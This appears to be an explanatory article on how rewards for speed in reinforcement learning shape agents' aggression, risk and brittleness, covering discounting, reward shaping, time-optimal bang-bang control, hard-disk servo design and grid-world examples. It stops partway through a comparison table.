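# Do rewards for reaching a goal quickly make agents aggressive and risky?

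## How a reward asks an agent to hurry

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use it to train simulated bodies to run, robot arms to reach for things, drones to race and language models to solve problems. The people who design the score usually want the task done quickly, and they often build this into the score, for example by subtracting a point for every moment before the agent reaches the goal. In control theory, the older study of how to steer machines, the fastest way to move a machine is usually to run its motors at their limits (engineers call this bang-bang control), which leaves no spare force to correct a mistake. How much trained agents behave this way depends partly on how the score rewards speed, and some ways of rewarding speed create less hurry than they seem to.

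### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position and velocity of a robot arm. The agent observes the state and picks an action, such as a torque for each joint. The rule it uses to pick actions from its observations is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an arrival, a crash or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to make the average return as large as possible.

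A reward function therefore ranks policies by their expected return, and for the purposes of training, a higher return means a better policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that defining the score differently typically changes the ranking. Time pressure is any part of a reward that makes an earlier arrival worth more than a later one.

### Four sources of time pressure

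The plainest source is a per-step penalty, a fixed negative reward for every step before the goal:

r = −1 on each step until the agent reaches the goal

An agent that gets a reward of −1 at each step and reaches the goal after T steps has a return of −T, so faster arrivals have higher returns. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call tasks with this reward minimum-time tasks in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They end an episode only when the robot reaches the goal. If a time limit runs out first, they move the robot to a new starting position, subtract a penalty for the reset and keep counting steps. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385.

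Other designers combine a smaller time penalty with other reward terms. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm loses 0.05 on every step, loses another 0.2 on each step it spends inside an obstacle, and gains 1.0 for each unit of distance it closes. The step penalty is meant to discourage long detours. In *GLST* (2026), robots navigate through a chain of goals, and the reward combines a constant time penalty with a separate speed penalty meant to prevent "overly aggressive motion". Its designers apparently did not trust the other terms to limit the robot's speed.

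A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each later reward once per step of delay. The return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent earns +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Without discounting, it has no reason to arrive early, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. With a discount factor γ, arriving on step T is worth γ^(T−1), so at γ = 0.99 each step of delay reduces that value by 1%. The same thesis notes that a lower γ tends to make training with neural networks more stable, so a designer may choose one for stability and unintentionally make the agent hurry. Discounting can also affect language-model agents. In *IterResearch* (2025), agents that answered research questions took 5.7% fewer steps on average with γ = 0.995.

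*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a second interpretation of discounting, in which 1 − γ is the chance that some outside event ends the episode at any given step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then faces, at every step, a 1% chance of losing all future reward, whatever it does. This is a poor model of crashing because the chance of a crash depends heavily on what the agent does.

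The time pressure also depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 69 steps is worth about half as much. Vasan and colleagues give 10 to 125 actions per second as the common range in robot control, so those 69 steps can take anywhere from about half a second to seven seconds. Knox and colleagues treat the omission of the discount factor or step duration from a paper as a warning sign about its reward design.

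A progress reward is the distance to the goal that the agent closed in the last step. If d is the distance left before the step and d′ the distance left after it,

r = d − d′

Designers like it because it gives feedback on every step, where a reward at the goal alone leaves the agent to stumble on the goal by chance. A speed bonus is a reward for the current speed v as a share of the top speed V, with some weight c:

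r = c · v/V

MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of a driving simulator, lists both as defaults, with a weight of 1.0 on progress along the road and 0.1 on speed, where V is 80 km/h. A second driving simulator, in highway-env's *Rewards*, measures speed from a minimum v₀ and subtracts a term for collisions:

r = a · (v − v₀)/(V − v₀) − b · (1 if the car has collided, otherwise 0)

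### What the rewards add up to

A faster agent earns more progress reward on each step, which looks like an incentive to hurry. But it also has fewer steps in which to earn. Over three steps the sum is

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) = d₀ − d₃

The intermediate distances cancel for a trip of any length. The remaining distance at the goal is zero, so the total reward is d₀, the distance at the start. An agent that begins 100 m away collects 100 whether it takes 50 steps or 5,000. Without discounting, a progress reward therefore encourages the agent to move toward the goal but gives it no incentive to arrive sooner.

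Discounting changes this, because early metres now count for more than late ones. An agent that covers the 100 m at constant speed in T steps closes 100/T metres on each of them, and its return is

G = (100/T) · (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a 50-step trip has a return of 2 × 39.5, or about 79, and a 100-step trip has a return of about 63. The table shows the same two trips under each kind of reward, for an agent whose top speed is 2 m per step.

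| Reward | 50 steps, no discount | 100 steps, no discount | 50 steps, γ = 0.99 | 100 steps, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −50 | −100 | −39.5 | −63.4 |
| +1 at the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Progress, in metres | 100 | 100 | 79.0 | 63.4 |
| Speed, as a share of top speed | 50 | 50 | 39.5 | 31.7 |

On a road with an end, the speed bonus is a progress reward in other units, because a car at half speed earns half as much per step for twice as many steps. When the episode lasts a fixed time, the bonus rewards hurrying, since a faster car covers more road. The version in highway-env rewards hurrying in both cases, because a car at the minimum speed earns nothing however long it drives. If the minimum speed v₀ is half of V and a is 1, the 50-step trip returns 50 and the 100-step trip returns 0.

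Another kind of reward penalizes an agent for being far from the goal instead of rewarding it for getting closer. In one of the reward functions that Vasan and colleagues compared, a robot arm receives a penalty on every step equal to its remaining distance to the target. On the 100 m trip, these penalties would total 2,450 over 50 steps and 4,950 over 100. This puts the agent under strong time pressure, although the reward has no term for time.

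These calculations assume that the agent reaches the goal. If a crash ends the episode, a per-step penalty can make crashing early score better than arriving late. With a penalty of 1 per step, crashing after 5 steps returns −5, while arriving after 50 returns −50. The designers of highway-env forbid negative rewards for this reason and shift all rewards into the range from 0 to 1. They say the shift leaves the best policy unchanged, but that is true only when the agent's behaviour cannot alter how long the episode lasts. Otherwise, adding a constant to every step's reward changes how much the agent gains or loses by ending the episode early. Positive rewards on every step have the opposite bias, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which discusses reward functions written by language models, warns that such rewards can favour long episodes and delayed endings.

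### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a progress reward to some other reward that defines the task, purely to speed up learning. This practice is reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy as it was. Their method starts from a potential Φ, any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

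F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps the discounted extras come to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The middle terms cancel even with discounting, as they did for plain progress. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, the added rewards total −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An episode cut short by a time limit leaves a small remainder. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to keep the best policy best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

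With minus the distance as the potential, the extra reward splits into familiar pieces:

F = (d − d′) + (1 − γ)d′

Here d − d′ is ordinary progress, and (1 − γ)d′ is a small bonus proportional to the distance still to go. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, derive this split for potentials in general. At γ = 0.99 the bonus is 0.5 on a step that ends 50 m from the goal. Its discounted sum is 21 for the 50-step trip and 37 for the 100-step trip. These amounts equal what discounting had removed, so both trips return 100 again. The pressure to hurry in a discounted progress reward therefore comes entirely from leaving out this bonus. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about any reward for stepwise improvement, noting that under discounting the improvements no longer add up to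 start minus end. The correction leaves any time pressure in the task reward unchanged. If the task gives −1 per step, an agent with correct shaping still has that whole penalty to minimise.

Other additions to a reward can do more harm than adding some hurry. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus that rewards moving toward the goal but doesn't penalize moving away, so an agent can collect it for ever by stepping back and forth. In their grid tasks, shuttling between two neighbouring cells is worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal, and none of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. The robot-arm reward in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* has the same one-sided progress term, but its step penalty makes shuttling less rewarding. The penalty for a move forward and a move back totals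 0.1, so on those two terms alone, shuttling is worthwhile only if the forward move gains more than 0.1.

An agent can still behave unsafely when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, especially while it is learning. One of the tasks that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used has a line of lava with a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. Because the potential has to be zero there too, an agent halfway along the route gets about +0.5 in shaping reward for stepping into the lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Stepping into the lava is never the best choice over a whole episode, but a policy is close to random early in training, and agents whose potential was the straight-line distance died more than twice as often then. Knox and colleagues caution that "safe" shaping in this literature means shaping that does not harm learning, and does not refer to physical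 safety. They found shaping of some kind in 13 of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, often as a hint about good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

### Shorter paths and faster paths

In a grid where every move covers one cell, the shortest path is also the fastest. When speed can vary, a longer path can be faster. A robot that can cross 100 m of cluttered room at 1 m/s, or go around through 150 m of empty corridor at 2 m/s, arrives 25 seconds sooner by the corridor. Time pressure can therefore lead an agent to take a shorter path, which tends to bring it closer to obstacles, or to move faster and use more force, which sometimes means taking a roomier route. A drone can respond in both ways, while an agent in a grid world can only shorten its path.

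### Aggressive, risky and brittle

The worry about hurried agents is that they are aggressive, risky and brittle. These are separate claims, and each has to be checked in the nine cases, which range from a braking mass to language models. An agent is aggressive if it uses most of the available speed or force, or leaves small gaps to obstacles and people. It is risky if it fails with appreciable probability under the conditions it was trained in. It is brittle if it fails much more often when conditions differ from those assumed in its planning or training.

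Aggression can be measured by how much of the maximum force an agent's actuators (its motors and brakes) use, and how much of the time they are at that limit. It can also be measured by the gaps the agent leaves, either in metres or as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *How to Brake?* (2025), on emergency braking, includes time to collision in the reward, along with a penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Risk is the failure rate under training conditions, meaning the share of episodes that end in a crash, a fall or another failure. MetaDrive records crashes as a cost separate from the reward, so a researcher can count them even when the return is high. To measure brittleness, a researcher compares the same policy's failure rate under training conditions with its failure rate under changed conditions, such as a heavier load or a slippery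 floor.

A car that brakes at full force and stops just short of a wall in every simulated run is aggressive but not risky. If it hits the wall when the road is wet, it is brittle. A slow cleaning robot that falls down the stairs once a week is risky without being aggressive.

Still, aggression and risk often occur together. The simulated driver in *BXRL* (2026) first learned to avoid collisions and then sped up, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra crashes. In a maze experiment in *C-STEP* (2026), agents rewarded for closeness to the target took a faster, riskier path and collided more than agents whose reward also included empowerment, roughly a measure of how much an agent's actions can still influence what happens next. The experiment varied the empowerment term but not the reward for closeness, so it supports the claim that adding empowerment made agents more careful, but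 doesn't show how much of the original risk came from hurry.

A reward can also favour speed without making failure more likely. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the only reward is for success at the end and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the probability of success and, among equally successful policies, takes the fewest steps. The threshold for γ depends on the task, and below it an agent may accept some failures to save time.

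## A mass moved from rest to rest in minimum time

Control theorists can fully work out the fastest motion for only a few machines, the simplest being a mass on a straight line. This is a rough model of a car on an empty road, a lift between floors or the read head of a hard disk. The mass starts at rest some distance from a target and must come to rest there as soon as possible, using a motor and brakes of limited strength. Minimizing the elapsed time is the continuous version of minimizing a penalty of −1 per step. When nothing is random, a discounted reward at the goal leads to the same plan.

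### Why the best input is always at a limit

Let y be the position measured from the target, v the velocity and u the acceleration that the motor or brakes produce. A dot marks a rate of change:

ẏ = v, v̇ = u, with −a ≤ u ≤ a

The standard tool for this problem is the maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956. It turns a search over whole trajectories into a choice at each instant. Each quantity that describes the state gets a price, called a costate, which is roughly the time that a small increase in that quantity would save over the rest of the trip. At every moment, the best input is the one that maximises a function called the Hamiltonian, which adds up the value of the changes under way and subtracts the time they take:

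H = λ₁v + λ₂u − 1

Here λ₁ is the price of position and λ₂ the price of velocity. The principle also fixes how the prices change:

λ̇₁ = −∂H/∂y = 0
λ̇₂ = −∂H/∂v = −λ₁

So λ₁ is constant, and λ₂ plotted against time is a straight line. The input u appears only in the term λ₂u, so H is largest when u is at its upper limit if λ₂ is positive, and at its lower limit if λ₂ is negative. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the input switches at most once, as the lecture notes *Time-optimal control* conclude.

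λ₂ cannot be zero for the whole trip, which would make the Hamiltonian the same for every input. If it were, λ₁ would also be zero and H would equal −1, but the principle requires H = 0 along the best trajectory when the arrival time is free.

For a 100 m trip with a limit of 5 m/s², λ₂ starts at 0.2, which means that an extra 1 m/s at the start would save 0.2 s, the time the motor needs to produce it. λ₂ falls to zero at the halfway point and is negative after that, because the brakes then have to remove whatever speed the mass has. Unused force has no value in this calculation, so the best plan uses full force throughout.

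### When to brake

From rest, the mass accelerates at full force over the first half of the distance d and brakes at full force over the second. Each half takes √(d/a), so the whole trip takes

T = 2√(d/a)

Over 100 m at 5 m/s², the minimum time is 8.9 s. Braking starts at 50 m, where the mass is moving at 22.4 m/s, about 80 km/h.

The same reasoning gives a rule for any starting position and speed. A mass moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it should accelerate until its stopping distance equals the distance left, and then brake. The states where this happens form the switching curve:

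y = −v|v|/(2a)

*Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* (2019) writes the rule as a single function, y + sgn(v)·v²/2 for a limit of 1. The function is zero on the curve, and elsewhere its sign determines which limit to apply. ("Double integrator" is the engineers' name for this system, because integrating the input twice gives the position.)

On the switching curve, the mass needs all its braking force to stop in time. This leaves it no control authority, meaning spare force to correct an error, in the braking direction.

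### The price of a reserve

Suppose the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s². The mass now needs 55.6 m to stop but has only 50 m, so it passes the target at about 7.1 m/s and stops 5.6 m beyond it. The plan is aggressive and brittle without being risky. If there is a wall at the target, a 10% loss of braking force turns a perfect stop into a collision at 25 km/h.

Planning for 4 m/s² instead takes 10.0 s, about 12% longer. The mass starts braking at the same place but at 20 m/s, so brakes limited to 4.5 m/s² can still stop it on target. If the fault instead weakens every braking command by 10%, the controller has to detect the shortfall and command 4.4 m/s² to get 4 m/s², which is still within the limit of 5 m/s².

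The two sides of this trade grow at different rates. If the brakes deliver a fraction β of their planned strength, the fastest plan passes the target at

v = √((1 − β)·a·d)

If the braking force falls 1% short, the mass reaches the target at 2.2 m/s. But planning with 1% less force lengthens the trip by only about 0.5%. Close to the limit, a slightly longer trip greatly reduces the damage from small faults.

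Since the fault is in the brakes, the mass can still accelerate fully and needs a reserve only for braking. Accelerating at 5 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s² takes 9.5 s, about 6% longer than the fastest trip. Capping the speed at 15 m/s is worse. The trip takes 9.7 s, and because the plan still brakes at full force, the weakened brakes let the mass pass through the target at 4.7 m/s.

The minimum-energy plan instead minimizes the total of u² over a trip of fixed duration T. The Hamiltonian then contains −u² in place of −1, and the best input is λ₂/2. Because λ₂ falls linearly, the input declines in a straight line from forward acceleration to braking, without a jump. The force is largest only at the first and last instants, where it equals 6d/T². To keep this within 5 m/s², the trip must take at least √(6d/a), or about 11.0 s. The total of u² is then 41% of the fastest plan's total. If a designer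 penalizes both time and the size of the input (an action penalty), the best plan lies between these two, with a gradual change from acceleration to braking in the middle and possibly full force at the ends.

The table compares these plans. The last column is for a mass that follows the planned input without correction and cannot brake harder than 4.5 m/s².

| Plan for 100 m | Time | Top speed | Speed at the target with weak brakes |
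|---|---|---|---|
| Full force both ways | 8.9 s | 22.4 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s², brake at 4 m/s² | 9.5 s | 21.1 m/s | 0 |
| Full force, speed capped at 15 m/s | 9.7 s | 15.0 m/s | 4.7 m/s |
| 4 m/s² both ways | 10.0 s | 20.0 m/s | 0 |
| Minimum energy | 11.0 s | 13.7 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

Time pressure is only part of the reason the fastest plan has no braking reserve. The model also assumes that the brakes always work, so a reserve could never save time. Suppose instead that the model includes brakes that are sometimes weak, and that the mass can safely run past the target and come back. A trip with an overshoot then takes about 11.6 s. A plan that brakes at 4.5 m/s² takes 9.2 s every time, and it is faster on average than the plan with no reserve if the brakes are weak on more than about 9% of trips. Time pressure alone can therefore justify a reserve, but only if faults are fairly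 common. If they are rarer, the planner needs a separate penalty for overshooting to justify one.

Simulations of a racing car provide some evidence from a more realistic machine. Gulisano, Masoni and Gabiccini (2026), in *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty*, planned the fastest line through one sector of the Barcelona circuit, and then slower lines that kept a margin below the tyres' grip limit. An automatic driver followed each line 1,000 times, with random pushes in a slow corner and small random changes to the car's mass distribution and drag. A run counted as surviving if neither axle stayed at the grip limit for longer than 0.1 s. The survival rate was 11.1% on the fastest line and 58.5% on the most cautious one, where the median time was 1.6% longer (10.67 s compared with 10.50 s).

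Those survival figures exaggerate the danger, because a "failed" run usually wasn't a crash. The car still reached the end of the sector in 984 of 1,000 runs on the fastest line, compared with all 1,000 on the cautious line. The fastest line mostly lost reserve grip. Gulisano and colleagues say they tightened the grip limit instead of just adding a sensitivity penalty to the objective because the penalty would move the plan along the limit but not off it.

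### What feedback can correct

So far the mass has switched to braking at a fixed time, 4.47 s. If the motor delivers only 4.5 m/s² during acceleration, the mass stops 14.5 m short. A controller that measures position and speed and compares them with the switching curve starts braking at 52.6 m instead, and the mass arrives on target 0.24 s late.

Feedback doesn't correct for weak brakes in the same way. The controller detects the fault only when it starts to brake, and by then the recomputed plan calls for full braking, which it is already applying. If the controller had been given the brakes' true strength at the start, it would have braked from 47.4 m and lost only 0.24 s. On the switching curve, it can correct only for brakes that are stronger than expected, by easing off.

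Engineers therefore often divide the actuator's range in advance. Kosut and Kabuli (1991), in *Adaptive and Non-Linear Control for Rapid Maneuvering of Flexible Structures*, studied how to turn large optical systems in space quickly. In one of their examples, the planned motion may use half of the available force, and the other half is reserved for rejecting disturbances. They state that setting aside less force for disturbances makes the motion faster but increases the errors that disturbances cause. With flexible structures, the force must also switch at moments that don't set the structure vibrating, which is difficult because engineers know the vibration frequencies only approximately.

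*Robustified Time-optimal Point-to-point Motion Planning and Control under Uncertainty* (2025) also subtracts a safety margin from the control limits before planning. It compares a single plan with repeated replanning during the motion, and finds that replanning needs much less computing time for similar performance, with little change in how fast the system moves.

A feedback controller can also use up the reserve by correcting too hard. In *Saturation-Aware Robust Trajectory Optimization for Reusable Launch Vehicles via Differentiable Physics* (2026), one controller for a landing rocket tracks its path so tightly that it commands larger corrections than the engine can make. A further disturbance could then leave no steering force to keep the rocket upright. The alternative design allows larger deviations from the path and keeps the engine's swivel within its limit of 10 degrees either way.

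Another way to use feedback is to prescribe speed as a function of the distance left. After a disturbance, the machine then continues from wherever it is instead of rushing to catch up with a timetable. *Profile-Anchored Control* (Sætre and Pedersen, 2026) gives a controller of this kind that returns exactly to the planned motion in finite time, even when the load and the actuator's strength are unknown, and illustrates it on a simulated lift. The basic model puts no upper limit on the input, so whoever chooses the speed profile still has to leave enough force for corrections.

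Feedback also causes a problem near the target. The minimum-time rule always applies full force in one direction or the other, and close to the target a tiny error in measured position or speed can change which direction it selects. The input then flips back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. *Time-optimal control* shows this in a simulation with no noise. The mass starts 1 unit from the target, moving away at speed 1, with a force limit of 1. In theory, the input switches once, at 2.22 s, and the mass arrives at 3.45 s. In the simulation, the input switches at about 2.2 s, but near 3.5 s it begins switching very fast and the program becomes extremely slow. Small numerical errors are enough to cause this, and a real machine adds sensor noise and delay.

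### How hard disks gave up a little speed

Hard-disk makers needed a practical answer because a disk's servo (the controller that positions the magnetic head) has to move the head to a new track quickly and then hold it there precisely. Hu and Gao describe track-seeking as one of the servo's basic modes in *A two-degree-of-freedom time-optimal solution for hard disk drive servo problems*. In 1987 Michael Workman, an IBM engineer on study leave at Stanford, set out the proximate time-optimal servomechanism (PTOS), which became the usual solution. Kosut and Kabuli reprint two papers on PTOS that Workman wrote with Kosut and Gene Franklin.

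With e for the distance left, the minimum-time rule for a mass approaching the target is

u = a · sgn(√(2ae) − v)

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The square root is the highest speed from which the mass can still stop in time. PTOS changes the rule to

u = a · sat(k₂(f(e) − v))

Here sat leaves numbers between −1 and 1 as they are and clips the rest. A large speed error still produces full force, but a small one now produces a small force, in proportion to the gain k₂. The speed curve f also changes:

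f(e) = (k₁/k₂)·e when e ≤ 1/k₁
f(e) = √(2αae) − 1/k₂ when e is larger

Near the target, a straight line replaces the square root, whose slope becomes infinite at zero, so the head settles smoothly. Farther away, the factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the braking calculation to assume only part of the available force. Workman and colleagues call α the acceleration discount factor, which is unrelated to the discount factor γ of reinforcement learning. The small offset 1/k₂ makes the straight line and the square-root curve meet without a jump.

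PTOS accelerates at full force and holds a reserve only for braking, like the second plan in the table. For long moves, where the final settling hardly matters, it multiplies the travel time by

√((1 + α)/(2α))

At α = 0.95 the move takes 1.3% longer, whatever the distance. In a stability proof, Workman and colleagues set α to 1 minus the share of the force that disturbances and modelling errors could take up in the worst case. They consider the resulting condition too conservative for modelling errors but very reasonable for disturbances.

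PTOS still depends on an estimate of the actuator's strength. When the simulated controller started with an estimate 50% too high, it braked too late and overshot, as the mass with weak brakes does. When the estimate started 50% too low, it approached too slowly. Workman and colleagues therefore added an adaptive version, which estimates the strength from the observed motion and adjusts the speed curve to match.

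Disk-drive manufacturers widely used their own modifications of PTOS, according to *Sliding Mode Proximate Time-Optimal Servomechanism* (2005) by Lee, of Samsung. Lee says that pure time-optimal control "can hardly be used in practice" because it isn't robust to noise and uncertainty. It is less clear how much speed the manufacturers gave up. Workman and colleagues took α to be usually 0.9 to 0.99, and Lee's example uses 0.975. But Salton, Chen and Fu, in *Improved Control Design Methods for Proximate Time-Optimal Servomechanisms* (2012), put the typical range in practice at 0.5 to 0.8. With those values, the formula above gives moves that take 6% to 22% longer than the minimum time.

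Later designs recovered much of this time. *Improved proximate time-optimal sliding-mode control of hard disk drives* (2001) reports seek times 5–50% shorter than with conventional PTOS. Salton and colleagues traced the low values of α to the simple linear controller that takes over near the target, which overshoots unless the approach is gentle. They built one controller that adds damping close to the target and another that needs no α. On a linear motor, with moves of 1 to 70 mm and overshoot limited to 0.03 mm, both were considerably faster than PTOS and close to the simulated minimum time. PTOS had lost much of its time settling smoothly, which the new controllers did faster. A reserve can still be necessary, because Salton and colleagues knew their motor's strength and used a separate compensator for friction and disturbances, and a machine whose brakes weaken unexpectedly has neither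 advantage.

### When the fastest input is not bang-bang

The derivation assumed that only the force is limited and that λ₂ is never zero for more than an instant. If either assumption fails, the force that minimizes the time can take values between its limits.

A speed cap is the simplest case. In *Minimum time trajectory with velocity constraints*, Yunlong adds a cap to the problem of flying a four-rotor drone between two points. Without the cap, the solution is bang-bang. In the 100 m example with a cap of 15 m/s, the drone accelerates for 3 s, coasts at the cap with zero force for 3.7 s, and brakes for 3 s.

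Limits on jerk smooth the jump from full acceleration to full braking, and jerk then becomes the natural input. *Think Fast* (2025), which plans arm movements for intercepting projectiles, models each joint this way, with limits on its motion as well as on the jerk. The fastest solution is "bang-off-bang", meaning that the jerk is either at a limit or zero. If the jerk of the mass in the 100 m example is limited to 10 m/s³, the mass needs half a second to build up full force, and the trip takes 9.5 s. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026) handles limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and torque together for robot arms. It keeps the arm's path fixed and adjusts the timing so that the arm moves faster wherever the limits allow.

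The remaining exception is a singular arc, a stretch of the trip on which the input's coefficient in the Hamiltonian stays at zero, so the Hamiltonian alone cannot determine the best input. For example, suppose a car drives at constant speed and can turn only so sharply. Its fastest route between two distant points, with a given heading at each, usually consists of a turn as sharp as the car can make, a straight line and another turn as sharp as the first. On the straight line, the steering is centred, far from either limit, because any turn would lengthen the route.

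A control input can use all the available capacity without being bang-bang. A racing driver blends braking and steering continuously, and neither control need be at its limit. But both depend on the same tyre grip, and on the fastest line through the slow corner that Gulisano and colleagues studied, the car uses all of it.

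## Grid worlds where the short route is dangerous

The mass on a line could fail only if its brakes did, because nothing else in the model was random. In a grid world, a small map of squares that an agent crosses one move at a time, a short route may pass a hazard that the agent sometimes slips into by chance. The reward determines whether the time saved is worth the risk. Grids are also small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly, so any risk that policy takes comes from the reward and not from poor learning.

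### A good exit and a bad exit

A standard example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. Its grid has four columns and three rows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Reaching an exit ends the episode with a reward of +1 or −1, and every other square gives the same small reward, −0.04 in the basic version.

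From the bottom of column 3, the agent can reach the good exit in three moves by going up. This route passes the bad exit, and each move up from the square beside it has a 10% chance of slipping into it. The way around the wall takes seven moves. Russell and Norvig give the best policy for several ranges of the penalty. The table adds the average number of steps from the bottom of column 3 and the chance of ending in the bad exit, both calculated by solving the grid's equations for each policy.

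| Penalty per step | Best route from the bottom of column 3 | Average steps | Bad exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | Around the wall, with no risk anywhere | 10.3 | 0% |
| 0.04 | Around the wall | 8.4 | 2.6% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Straight up, past the bad exit | 3.8 | 13.5% |
| Above 1.6284 | To the nearest exit, which is the bad one | 2.5 | 98.9% |

With the smallest penalties, the agent in the square beside the bad exit avoids risk by repeatedly pushing left into the wall until it slips up or down to safety. If the reward per step is positive, the agent avoids both exits and wanders forever. Six other policies are best at other penalty values. From the bottom of column 3, the short route becomes the best choice at a penalty of about 0.045, so at 0.04 the cautious route is only slightly better.

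Deliberately heading for the bad exit can be the best choice if the penalty per step is large enough. From the square beside the bad exit, an agent that aims for the good exit takes 2.33 steps on average and gets an average exit reward of 0.75. An agent that aims for the bad exit takes 1.38 steps and gets −0.82. Aiming for the bad exit saves 0.95 steps but lowers the exit reward by 1.57, so it gives a higher total reward once the penalty per step exceeds about 1.65. This is slightly above the published threshold of 1.6284, which explains a disagreement over this square. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, says the agent there still heads for the good exit when the penalty is above 1.6284, but this is correct only up to about 1.65.

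Time pressure matters less when a safe route is also short. Gao points out that two routes from the start square are equally short, and the one up the left side is safer. An agent that begins there goes up at both 0.04 and 0.0850, and its chance of ending in the bad exit rises only from 1.4% to 2.7%, mostly because it sometimes slips onto the other route.

A deadline can have the same effect as a large penalty. With three steps left, an agent at the bottom of column 3 has to go straight up to have any chance of reaching the good exit. With 100 steps left, it has time to go around. The best action then depends on the time remaining as well as the position.

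### The cliff walk

The way an agent learns can also change how close it goes to a hazard. In Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, the section *Q-learning* describes an agent that walks from one bottom corner of a grid to the other, with a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent always moves in the direction it picks, but during training it picks at random 10% of the time to explore.

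The example compares two learning rules. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step they move this estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′
SARSA: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that the agent takes next

Q-learning calculates its target as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, even when it is random. As a result, Q-learning learns the path along the cliff edge, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

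In the textbook's grid, which has 4 rows and 12 columns, the path along the cliff edge takes 13 moves and the path along the top takes 17. The agent acts randomly 10% of the time, and a quarter of those actions would take it off the cliff, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each square beside the cliff. Over the whole edge, it falls on about a quarter of its attempts. These falls lose more reward than the shorter path saves, so Q-learning, which learns the edge path, collects less reward than SARSA during training. The edge path is still better for an agent that makes no random moves.

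If the designer gradually reduces the random actions to zero, both rules end up with the edge path, because SARSA was cautious only because of the noise in training. The edge path is then aggressive, since it leaves no gap, but it isn't risky, since the agent no longer slips. It is brittle, because the agent would start falling again if the floor caused even occasional slips.

### How much failure a reward tolerates

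In both examples, the risky plan saves time but may fail. The indifference point is the failure rate at which a reward function rates the risky plan and the safe plan equally. For simple rewards, calculating it takes only a line or two.

Suppose the agent earns +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, with a discount factor γ. A safe route takes T steps and always succeeds. A risky route is 20 steps shorter and succeeds with probability p. The risky route has the higher expected return if

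p · γ^(T−21) > γ^(T−1), that is, p > γ^20

At γ = 0.99, γ^20 is 0.82, so the agent accepts a failure rate of up to 18% to save 20 steps. At γ = 0.999, it accepts up to 2%. The length of the safe route cancels out, so the agent takes the same risk to save 20 steps on a trip of 50 as on a trip of 5,000. The size of the goal reward also cancels out, so raising it from 1 to 1,000 to stress the importance of arriving doesn't change the best policy.

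A crash penalty does change it. If a crash at the end of the short route costs D times what the goal pays, the indifference point becomes

(1 − γ^20)/(1 + D)

At γ = 0.99, a crash penalty equal to the goal reward halves the failure rate the agent tolerates, to 9%. If a crash ends the episode without a penalty, as it may in training for drone races, the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards.

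Now suppose that there is no discounting, each step costs 1 and a crash costs D. The safe route returns −T. The risky route, with failure rate q, returns about −(T − 20) − qD, which is higher if

q < 20/D

The table compares the two kinds of reward.

| Steps saved | γ = 0.99, goal only | γ = 0.999, goal only | 1 per step, D = 100 | 1 per step, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
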